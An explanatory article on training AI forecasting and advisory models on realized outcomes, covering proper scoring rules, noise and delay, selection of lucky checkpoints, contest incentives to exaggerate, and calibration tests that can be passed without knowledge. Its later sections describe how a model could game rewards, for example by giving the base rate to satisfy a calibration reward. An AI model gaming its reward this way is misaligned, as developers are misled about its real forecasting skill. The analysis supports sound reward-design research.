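# Training AI advisers on realized outcomes when feedback is noisy and slow

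## What it means to train an adviser on outcomes

An AI adviser is a language model that people consult about what is likely to happen or what they should do. One way to train it is to let it answer, wait to see what happens, and adjust the model so that answers like the successful ones become more common. The score used in training is called an outcome-based reward because it is computed from what happened after the forecast or decision. This method is attractive because nobody has to write an answer key. But good results can come from luck, and results can take years to arrive or, for some questions, never arrive.

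AI systems now match strong human forecasters on short questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from people with exceptional forecasting records. An AI has also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). So people have begun to ask these systems for strategic advice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes companies that already offer forecasts of what would follow if some condition held, as well as hopes of using automated forecasters in AI policy and grantmaking.

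### Forecasts and recommendations

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 40% chance of rain this afternoon, while a recommendation proposes an action, such as taking an umbrella. *bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, an essay on why so few organisations use forecasting, describes this as the difference between "will Y happen?" and "should we do X?"

A decision rule turns a forecast into a recommended action. Suppose that carrying an umbrella all day is a nuisance of 1, whether or not it rains, and a soaking is a nuisance of 5. The expected nuisance of going without is 5 times the chance of rain, so the walker should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is above 20%. A walker in a good raincoat, who rates a soaking at only 1.25, should carry one only when the chance is above 80%. If both accept a 40% forecast, only the first should carry an umbrella.

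An adviser can forecast well and still recommend badly if it misjudges the stakes or never considers the best option. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the M6 financial forecasting competition as a case where predictive skill did not lead to profitable decisions. Stakes also matter when someone grades the advice afterwards. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) objects to grading decisions by plain accuracy partly because that treats every error as equally serious. A doctor who sends a melanoma patient home makes a much worse error than one who orders a biopsy of a harmless mole, but plain accuracy counts each as one error.

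Recommendations are also harder to check than forecasts. A rain forecast can be checked against the weather, which the forecast doesn't affect. After a recommendation, people see only what followed from the action they took. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of routing a message to one unit of an organisation, where the result shows whether that unit was the right one but not which other unit would have been.

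### Good decisions and good results

Suppose the forecast gives a 95% chance of rain, a walker takes an umbrella, and the day stays dry. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022) uses this case to distinguish the quality of a decision from the quality of its result. Taking the umbrella was still the right choice given what the walker knew that morning. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who explains that a decision under uncertainty is a bet and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

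Good and bad decisions can each have good or bad results. Of these four combinations, Amstat News' *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026) singles out a bad decision with a good result, "dumb luck", as the dangerous one, because it teaches people to repeat bad decisions. A person who reflects might resist repeating them, but outcome-based training of a model has no such check unless the developers add one, because it works by making rewarded behaviour more frequent.

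Outcomes carry some information about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as some evidence of a bad decision. They also compare learning from outcomes to drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition. One draw is very weak evidence of the proportion of red cards, but many draws are strong evidence, so a judge needs outcomes from a sequence of similar decisions to learn much. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, is stricter, and accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

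Outcome-based training therefore depends heavily on repetition. Without it, developers can use a process-based reward, which scores the research and reasoning without using the outcome, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria for a human or AI judge). Evaluators already grade business advice this way. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) scored AI answers to management problems on qualities such as actionability and justification, which a judge can assess without waiting for business results.

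### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who says 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so training needs a formula that gives partial credit.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for knowing nothing. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score as the training reward, so higher was better.

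The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. The same 70% forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't. The log score penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score, whose worst value is 1. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, so developers have to keep probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1.

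Both formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Many obvious choices of reward lack this property. For example, a model that earns 1 for picking the right answer and 0 otherwise gets the same reward whether it gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%. *Narrow Decision Models* predicts that a model trained on that reward will end up overconfident.

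Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 90% on a hundred questions and 75 of the events happen, the forecaster is overconfident by 15 percentage points at that level. Researchers often sort forecasts into ten bins, measure the gap in each, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error. Calibration applies only to groups of forecasts. Xu and colleagues note that even under perfect calibration, about 30% of the events given a 0.7 forecast don't happen.

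A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score and the log score reward both calibration and discrimination.

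### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high one. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, apply this to forecasting in a fairly pure form. They collect news articles published up to some date and write a yes-or-no question about an event that should be settled later. The model sees only what was public at that date, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a probability. A separate language model, with access to later news but not to the forecast, then resolves the question, meaning that it determines whether the event happened. The reward is the forecast's log score, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the model.

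The team used events that had already resolved when training began, so they could train the model without waiting for outcomes in real time. The 5,120 training questions carry prediction dates from July 2024 to January 2025. Every event resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model couldn't simply remember the answer.

The adjustment step uses a policy gradient, which changes the model's policy a little at a time. The policy is the set of probabilities with which the model produces its possible outputs. In *Lecture 3* of a course on training language models, Lambert summarizes the rule: "Make actions more likely when they lead to better outcomes." To apply it, the developers sample attempts at a question. Each attempt, from the first word of reasoning to the final answer, is called a rollout. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with a baseline, roughly the reward expected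 on that question. It then makes rollouts above the baseline more likely and rollouts below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it.

Turtel and colleagues used a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), taking four rollouts per question and using their average reward as the baseline. For example, suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and four rollouts give it 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%. The table lists each rollout's log score minus the group average.

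| Forecast in the rollout | If the event happens | If it does not | Average over many such events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.37 | −1.07 | −0.06 |
| 70% | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| 60% | −0.04 | +0.32 | +0.07 |
| 40% | −0.44 | +0.72 | −0.09 |

The 70% forecast is the best of the four, but it isn't reinforced most under either outcome. Training mostly favours the 90% forecast if the event happens and the 40% forecast if it doesn't. The 70% forecast does best only on average over many comparable events. Comparing attempts at the same question removes the luck they share, such as drawing an easy or hard question, but not the luck in whether the event happens.

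In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues also update the model on all the text of a rollout, not just the final number, because they score only the end of the rollout and not each step. If the 90% rollout relied on a flimsy rumour and the event happened, the model becomes a little more likely to rely on flimsy rumours. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) argues more generally that outcome-only rewards may reinforce shortcuts, because a lucky guess can be correct and a well-supported forecast can be wrong.

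### Noise, delay and scarcity

Developers first succeeded with this kind of training in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer at once. A model that answers 408 to 17 × 24 earns the reward every time, even if its reasoning was flawed. In forecasting, events that a model rightly gives a 70% chance still fail to happen three times in ten, and no improvement in the model will remove this noise.

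Scores become more reliable with more questions. Suppose each of a set of independent questions has a 70% chance of resolving yes, and one forecaster says 70% on all of them while a rival says 90%. The rival has the better log score 70% of the time after one question, about 15% after ten, and about 4% after fifty. A model can therefore learn a good deal about how confident to be from a few thousand resolved questions, but from only a handful it can easily learn the wrong level of confidence.

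Delay limits where those thousands can come from. A question's horizon is the time between the forecast and its resolution, and in *Future-as-Label* horizons run from days to several weeks. Developers can avoid the wait by training on old questions, but only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes. For five-year questions, they would have to use a model whose knowledge stops five years ago or wait five years. They might instead score a five-year plan after one year, but then they would reward whatever looks good at that point, including gains whose downsides haven't shown up yet.

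Scarcity is the worst of the three difficulties because waiting may yield few outcomes, or none. Five examples show the different ways they combine.

| Question | Noise | Delay | Resolutions to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will this share price be next week? | Very high | A week | Thousands |
| Will this government fall within 90 days? | Moderate | Up to three months | Many similar questions, in different countries |
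| Should the company buy its rival? | High | Several years | A few per company |
| Will this policy deter an attack? | High | Open-ended | Very few, and success means that nothing happens |
| Is this a good plan for governing advanced AI? | Unknown | Years or decades | One at most |

Weekly movements in share prices are mostly noise, but there are so many of them that a small amount of real skill can eventually show. The 90-day political question is close to the best case because the wait is bearable, the answer is usually clear, and a model can practise on hundreds of similar questions. However, an election in one country is only a rough guide to a coalition crisis in another.

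With the merger, the adviser makes a recommendation instead of a forecast. Recommending a bold acquisition is high-variance advice, meaning its results vary widely and sometimes look excellent by chance. The company's accounts may show the savings from closing duplicate offices in the first year, well before they show the harm from engineers leaving. Even after ten years, nobody can look up how the company would have done without the deal.

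Deterrence is even harder to evaluate. If no attack comes, the policy may have worked, or the other side may never have intended to attack. Suppose an adviser recommends a bluff that raises the yearly chance of war from 1% to 3%. There would still be no war in 97% of years, so rewarding the adviser for each peaceful year would usually reward the bluff.

A plan for governing advanced AI may be tried only once, and people could disagree afterwards about whether it succeeded. Developers can still train an adviser on the outcomes of smaller steps along the way, such as whether a bill passes or a treaty gains signatories. This would teach it to predict whether those steps will succeed, which is a different skill from judging whether the plan is wise.

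## How rewarding results can favour risky advice: the mathematics

If training maximizes the average reward over an unlimited supply of independent outcomes, it favours the advice with the highest expected value, however erratic its results, because luck averages out. This is why the honest 70% forecast came out ahead in the earlier example of four rollouts.

So a critic of outcome-based rewards has to explain why the averaging fails. The sample may be too small to include rare outcomes, developers may look only at which adviser scored highest, or the reward may leave out part of the loss.

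### Disasters that have not happened yet

Suppose safe advice earns +1 every time, while risky advice earns +2 with probability 0.99 and −400 with probability 0.01. The risky advice is much worse, with an expected value of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 400 = −2.02 per decision, but it will usually look better over a short record. The chance that fifty decisions pass without a loss is 0.99^50, or about 61%, and the risky adviser then finishes with 100 points against the safe adviser's 50.

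The average over all possible records is still correct. A single disaster in fifty decisions lowers the risky adviser's total to −302, and records with disasters pull the average total down to −101. But developers see only one record, and the most likely one is misleading.

More decisions help, although slowly at first.

| Decisions observed | Chance that the risky adviser is ahead |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
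| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 500 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Rarer disasters take longer records to detect. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, an observer needs about 300 decisions if the risk is 1% per decision, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

These figures assume that each decision's risk is independent of the others. If an adviser recommends fifty loans and one recession would sink them all, the fifty results provide closer to one result's worth of evidence than fifty. With a 1% chance of that recession, the record stays clean 99% of the time. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) prove an extreme version of this in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*. If every event in a forecasting contest is a copy of the first, no method of picking the winner can reliably find the best forecaster, however many events there are.

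### Keeping the best of many

Developers often save a model at several points in training, test these checkpoints, and keep the one with the highest score. This favours checkpoints whose scores vary a lot.

Suppose n candidates have the same true quality, and their test scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around it with standard deviation σ, a measure of spread. On average, the best score exceeds the true quality by σ times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This expected maximum is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Doubling σ doubles the average excess, even though the candidates are no better.

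So with enough candidates, erratic advisers can beat good ones. In the next table, cautious advisers have a true average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while bold advisers have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidates of each kind | Expected best score, cautious | Expected best score, bold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.31 | 1.54 |
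| 100 | 1.50 | 2.51 |

If a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten bold advisers, that adviser's test score will average 1.54, but its later results will average 0.

In practice some candidates are better than others, so the winner's lead partly reflects skill. If skill and luck are both normally distributed and luck has three times the standard deviation of skill, luck has nine times the variance, and only a tenth of the winner's lead over the average candidate will last. The obvious remedy is to test on more questions. With a hundred independent results per candidate instead of one, the spread due to luck falls to a tenth, and the best of a hundred bold advisers would average only 0.25.

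Selection can also happen during training. In some methods, developers sample several rollouts and train the model to imitate only the best one. In the earlier example of four rollouts, the 90% or the 40% forecast always scored best, so the model would never be trained to imitate the correct 70% forecast. A policy gradient that uses the size of each reward avoids this, because the 70% forecast earns a decent reward whether or not the event happens.

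### Contests with a single prize

Many forecasting contests give a prize only to whoever scores best. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but entrants in such a contest want to finish first.

Witkowski and colleagues illustrate the difference with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, she wins the prize only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which quadruples her estimated chance of winning to 80% but makes her expected Brier score worse by 0.0225.

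The statistician Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way in winning the 2017 March Machine Learning Mania, an annual contest on the data science website Kaggle in which entrants give probabilities for games in the US college basketball tournament. Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors, according to *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, an account by Landgraf's employer, Battelle. Landgraf modelled the games and rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that won prizes.

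The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) quotes Landgraf's estimates from an interview with Kaggle. An entry with Landgraf's honest probabilities had an estimated 15% chance of a top-five finish, compared with 25% for the optimized submission. This slightly overstates the strategy's advantage, because the contest allowed two entries and the 25% figure counts both. The estimates also come from Landgraf's own simulations, and a single win can't confirm them. But they show that a very good forecaster expected submitting honest probabilities to reduce the chance of a top-five finish.

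Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a non-random rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy in every case. They propose a lottery in which each of n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organizer scores the entrants with a proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, then raises or lowers each entrant's chance by 1/n times the gap between their score and the average score of the others.

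In the two-forecaster example, with 1 minus the Brier score as the rule, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 80%, and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honest reporting again gives her the best chance of winning, because that chance rises linearly with her score. The organizer has to subtract the others' average score from hers rather than divide her score by the total. The total changes with the outcome, so dividing by it would push forecasters towards the less likely result.

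The lottery encourages honesty, but it often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among a hundred entrants wins at most 2% of the time. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues propose running one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honest forecasting is still each entrant's best strategy, provided that entrants believe the events are independent.

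Ordinary contests can also elicit nearly honest forecasts without a lottery, but adding more questions is not enough to achieve this. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which an expert knows the true probabilities and the rivals, who know nothing, answer 50% to every question. Suppose the likelier outcome of each question has a 90% chance. If the expert says 90%, they beat the rivals on Brier score as long as more than 70% of the likelier outcomes happen. If they say 70% instead, more than 60% is enough. Understating the probabilities therefore protects the expert's lead against bad luck, and the paper shows that this incentive persists however many questions the contest has.

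The expert gains very little by this, because with 32 questions an honest expert would already win about 99.9% of the time. But the organizer would receive forecasts that are off by 20 percentage points on every question.

Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two forecasters stay nearly honest. Each must think the contest is close, with a chance of winning between about 20% and 80%, and must be uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and the events. In a close contest, a slightly better score raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so an entrant who wants to win does best by maximizing the expected score. This no longer holds for an entrant who is far behind, because a gamble that lowers the expected score may be the only way to catch up.

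More questions can therefore increase exaggeration, because a small difference in skill eventually makes a close contest one-sided. Monroe and colleagues expect a large field to bring exaggeration back even among skilled entrants, since each has to beat the best of all the others. They also conjecture that the best forecaster will usually still win. If that is right, a leaderboard could identify the best adviser even though everyone on it submits distorted forecasts.

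An AI adviser faces the same incentive if developers reward it for beating other models. Developers can avoid this by using the adviser's own proper score as the reward, because that reward rises linearly with the score, as does the chance of winning the lottery.

### Rewards that leave out part of the loss

The problems so far would shrink with enough independent outcomes and a reward based on scores instead of ranks. Leaving out losses is a worse problem, because more data doesn't reduce it.

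If developers cap the penalty at 50 to keep training stable, the risky advice that sometimes incurs a penalty of 400 has an expected reward of 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.48, which beats the safe advice. Any cap below 98 has this effect, and more data would make training increasingly certain to select the wrong advice. Delay can also favour the risky advice, because developers who compute the reward before the disaster happens will record +2 every time.

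Fund management has long had this problem. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) studies the common "two and twenty" contract, under which a manager takes 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above a benchmark, and pays nothing back after a loss.

Their example is Oz, an unskilled manager with $100 million of other people's money to invest. Oz sells about 111 options, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% probability occurs by the end of the year. The options sell for their expected value of $100,000 each, which brings in another $11 million. Oz puts everything into Treasury bills that yield 4%. There is a 90% chance that the event doesn't occur and the fund reports a return of 15.5%. Otherwise Oz owes the buyers $111 million, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million.

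Oz can repeat this every year and has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash. Foster and Young calculate that Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees over that time. Before fees, the investors' expected return is only about what they could have earned by buying Treasury bills themselves.

The trick works for almost any record that a skilled manager might produce. To beat the benchmark by a factor of x in a given year, an unskilled manager can arrange a bet that multiplies the fund by x with probability 1/x and otherwise loses everything. The bet has no expected gain over the benchmark, but when it succeeds, the result looks the same as a skilled manager's. An unskilled manager who repeats the bet every year for ten years has a 74% chance (1/1.03^10) of matching someone who beats the benchmark by 3% a year, and a 39% chance of matching someone who beats it by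 10% a year. More frequent reporting makes no difference, because the imitator can split the same bet into smaller daily ones.

Foster and Young show that penalties don't solve the problem either, at least when managers care only about their expected wealth. Suppose every manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund crashes. An imitator of the 3% record then has a 74% chance of earning the fee and a 26% chance of losing the deposit, so imitation loses money on average only if the fee is below about $3.4 million. But a manager who really could beat the benchmark by 3% a year would make the same amount by investing the deposit privately, so any fee low enough to keep out the imitator also drives away the skilled manager.

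The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks (rules that make managers return past bonuses) don't solve the problem unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

Only part of this result applies to AI advisers. The argument against penalties depends on skilled managers being free to refuse the terms. A model in training has no such freedom, so developers can penalize it for the whole loss. But they can't do so until the loss occurs, and before then an adviser who found a real advantage and one who took a hidden risk can have identical records. Developers would have to examine the advice itself to tell them apart, which is an argument for also using a process-based reward.

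### Why learners can also become too cautious

Learning from results can also make learners too wary of risky and unfamiliar options. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes this as the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards won't sit on a cold one either. A learner who has bad luck with an option stops trying it, and so never finds out that it was better than it looked. After good luck, the learner keeps trying the option and soon corrects the overestimate.

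A learner can underestimate an option without giving it up completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time.

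This happens because later results dilute a lucky start much more than an unlucky one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten further payoffs pull the expected average down to 1/6. If they average −1, the single further payoff raises it only to −2/3. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so it is largest for high-variance options. It shrinks as the number of trials grows.

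Better statistics only partly fix this. Denrell shows that learners have no bias on average if they start with accurate expectations and update them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. But under the usual assumption of normal distributions, most of them end up too pessimistic, and a minority who are too optimistic balance them out. Learning more slowly helps, according to Denrell and March, but the learner then spends longer on options that really are bad.

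Whether a short record makes an adviser too bold or too timid depends partly on which kind of event is rare. Most short records make a risk look better than it is when disasters are rare, and worse than it is when successes are rare. Suppose a venture loses 1 with probability 0.9 and earns 30 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is +2.1. A learner who gives up if the first five tries all lose will abandon this good venture 59% of the time.

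Among candidates of equal quality, the most erratic ones are the most likely to come first and also the most likely to come last. A developer who keeps only the best of ten will therefore favour erratic candidates, while one who drops only the worst will penalize them.

The hot stove effect also requires that the learner's choices determine which outcomes it gets feedback on. That holds for recommendations but not for most forecasts. Training on recommendations can make a model recommend an option so rarely that it hardly ever gets the evidence that would lead it to recommend that option more often again.

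### How many outcomes are enough

Suppose two advisers forecast the same independent questions, and one's true average Brier score is better by 0.01. The per-question differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. How many questions does an evaluator need to tell which adviser is better?

The usual standard allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of questions needed is (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ difference)², where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the first condition and 0.84 for the second. Here, that is (2.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01)² = 784 questions. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

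A model that answers thousands of short questions can reach that number easily. An adviser who makes one forecast for each of five strategic decisions a year would need about 157 years. After ten years and fifty forecasts, the smallest difference in score the evaluator could reliably detect would be about 0.04. After one year it would be about 0.125, which is half the score of someone who answers 50% to everything.

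The evaluator needs more questions when the questions are related. If they come in groups of ten, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the evaluator needs about 2,900 questions to learn as much as it would from 784 independent ones. Strategic decisions within one organization often depend on the same market or rival, so their score differences are likely to be correlated.

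The formula also assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation, which rare disasters make hard to estimate. In the example of the safe and risky advisers, the true standard deviation is about 40 points per decision, so the evaluator would need roughly 1,400 decisions to detect the risky adviser's disadvantage, or about 275 years at five decisions a year. But in a record of fifty decisions with no disaster, the risky adviser earns exactly 2 points every time and the safe adviser earns 1. An evaluator who estimated the standard deviation from that record would get zero and conclude with complete confidence that the risky adviser is better.

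## What proper scoring rules guarantee and what they do not

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate that a single-prize contest creates, but only if the forecaster cares solely about getting the best expected score. The short proof also shows that this guarantee is narrow.

### Why honest reports score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The earlier reward of 1 for picking the right answer is proper but not strictly proper, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, because many reports tie for the best. Absolute error, the distance between the report and the outcome, isn't proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects an error of 0.42 from reporting 70%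 and only 0.30 from reporting 100%.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster's report has no effect on the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p.

With the log score, the expected loss is also the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy, which depends only on p. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

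The next table applies both rules to a forecaster who believes 70%.

| Report | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.294 | −1.39 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely will get a better score by reporting 99% if the event happens. But the score is so much worse if it doesn't happen that exaggerating worsens the expected score by 0.084, which is (0.99 − 0.70)², as given by the formula.

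The guarantee still holds if developers multiply the score by a positive constant or add a constant to it, but not if they reshape it. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns against paying weather forecasters a bonus when their score passes some threshold. If the bonus goes to any forecast with a Brier score below 0.05, a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 70% can never earn it by saying so, but will earn it whenever the event happens by reporting 99%.

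Seismologists have used an improper, gambling-style score in which each model's reward depends on the other models' forecasts. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider 10,000 cases with a true earthquake probability of 0.1%, and score each model against a reference forecast of 0.5%. The score then has a 33% chance of favouring a model whose forecast is a third of the true probability, and almost no chance of favouring the model that is exactly right.

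### A good score can still be luck

Properness concerns expected scores, but an evaluator sees only actual scores. MacKay compares a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is off by 10 percentage points each time. If the true probabilities are near 50%, the less accurate forecaster has about a 16% chance of getting the better average Brier score after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

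In 2010, for example, MacKay won a World Cup prediction tournament in the University of York's mathematics department, with an average score over 64 matches 0.002 better than the runner-up's. By MacKay's rule of thumb, the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the lead exceeds about 0.02, so MacKay concludes that the win was probably lucky.

The rule of thumb comes from a bound. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by d, the gap between their average Brier scores over n independent questions has a standard deviation of at most d/√n. The bound depends on the forecasts and not on the results, so it doesn't fall to zero on a record without disasters, unlike the estimate in the earlier example of safe and risky advisers. But it applies only to advisers who state probabilities.

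### Honesty is not knowledge

Properness is defined by the score a forecaster expects given their own beliefs, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) makes explicit. Someone who believes 70% for a foolish reason should therefore still report 70%. In training, real outcomes determine the reward instead, so the average reward is highest for a model that reports how often events like the one in question happen, given the information it has. But the scoring rule can't guarantee that training will find such a model.

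To see how much of a score reflects knowledge, group the forecasts by the probability stated. If the forecaster says q for every event in a group and a fraction f_q of them happen, the algebra from the proof of properness gives that group an average Brier score of f_q(1 − f_q) + (q − f_q)². Averaging over all the groups, weighted by size, and writing f for the overall frequency of events, gives

Brier score = f(1 − f) − average of (f_q − f)² + average of (q − f_q)².

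The first term is the uncertainty in the questions, which no forecaster can change. The second measures discrimination, which lowers the score, and the third measures calibration error, which raises it.

In the city where it rains on 30 days out of 100, one forecaster says 30% every day and another says 50% every day. A meteorologist says 70% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days the meteorologist says 10%, and it rains on 6.

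| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always 50% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Meteorologist | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.154 |

It rained on only 60% of the days when the meteorologist forecast a 70% chance of rain, so the meteorologist is slightly overconfident. These forecasts are still much more helpful than those of the perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 30%. The Brier score correctly ranks the meteorologist higher, whereas a reward for calibration alone would favor the forecaster who always says 30%.

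Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. If the meteorologist had said 60% instead of 70%, the calibration error would have vanished and the score would have been 0.15. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) proves that a forecaster can make this kind of correction without hindsight. Each time they are about to say 70%, they instead state how often it rained on the earlier days when they would have said 70%. In the long run, this improves the Brier score by at least the original calibration error. The same correction can't help the forecaster who always says 30%, because they have not worked out which days are different.

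The uncertainty term makes it hard to compare scores on different questions, because a low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster with no skill can score 0.09 by saying 10% every day, which is better than the meteorologist's 0.154.

### Passing a calibration test without any knowledge

A forecaster who always states the base rate has to know it. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can become calibrated without even that knowledge, whatever the weather turns out to be.

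They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can win by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. If the forecaster chooses partly at random, Nature can't tailor the weather to the forecast in this way.

One method uses only the forecaster's own record. The forecaster looks for two neighbouring forecasts, say 40% and 50%, where it has rained on more than 40% of the "40%" days but on less than 50% of the "50%" days, and picks one of them at random. Rain would worsen the record at 40% but improve it at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. If the forecaster uses suitable odds for picking each forecast, the errors become negligible relative to the number of forecasts.

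*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a more general argument. If the forecaster knew Nature's plan, they could pass the test by reporting the chance of rain each day. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that they can pass without knowing the plan, by using a randomized strategy that works against every plan.

Stricter tests, such as checking calibration separately on even-numbered days or on days that follow rain, don't remove the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict in finite time and are likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For any such test, a forecaster who knows only the test can pass it with the same probability. Shmaya extended the result to essentially any test that uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes observed, including tests that can run forever.

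Examiners can avoid these results by looking at more than the forecaster's record. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot game. The test examines the forecasting method itself, including the forecasts the method would have produced if events had gone differently. Human experts can't easily supply those forecasts, but developers could get them from an AI model by running it on invented histories. However, Foster and Vohra note that a related test may need an extremely large number of periods to reject an ignorant forecaster.

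Gaming a test can also take far more computing power than running it. Foster and Vohra cite a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is infeasible on ordinary computers. The theorems therefore show that a way to pass exists, but they don't show that a model will find it in training.

An examiner can't tell from the log score alone whether a forecaster knows the true probabilities, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the weather is, which the examiner doesn't know. But if two forecasters answer the same questions and one of them knows the true probabilities, the examiner can eventually tell which one by comparing their records.

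Foster and Vohra's strategy needs an outcome after each forecast, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that answers a thousand questions at once. Such a model can satisfy a calibration reward more simply by learning the base rate of the training questions and giving it as every forecast.

### Rare events

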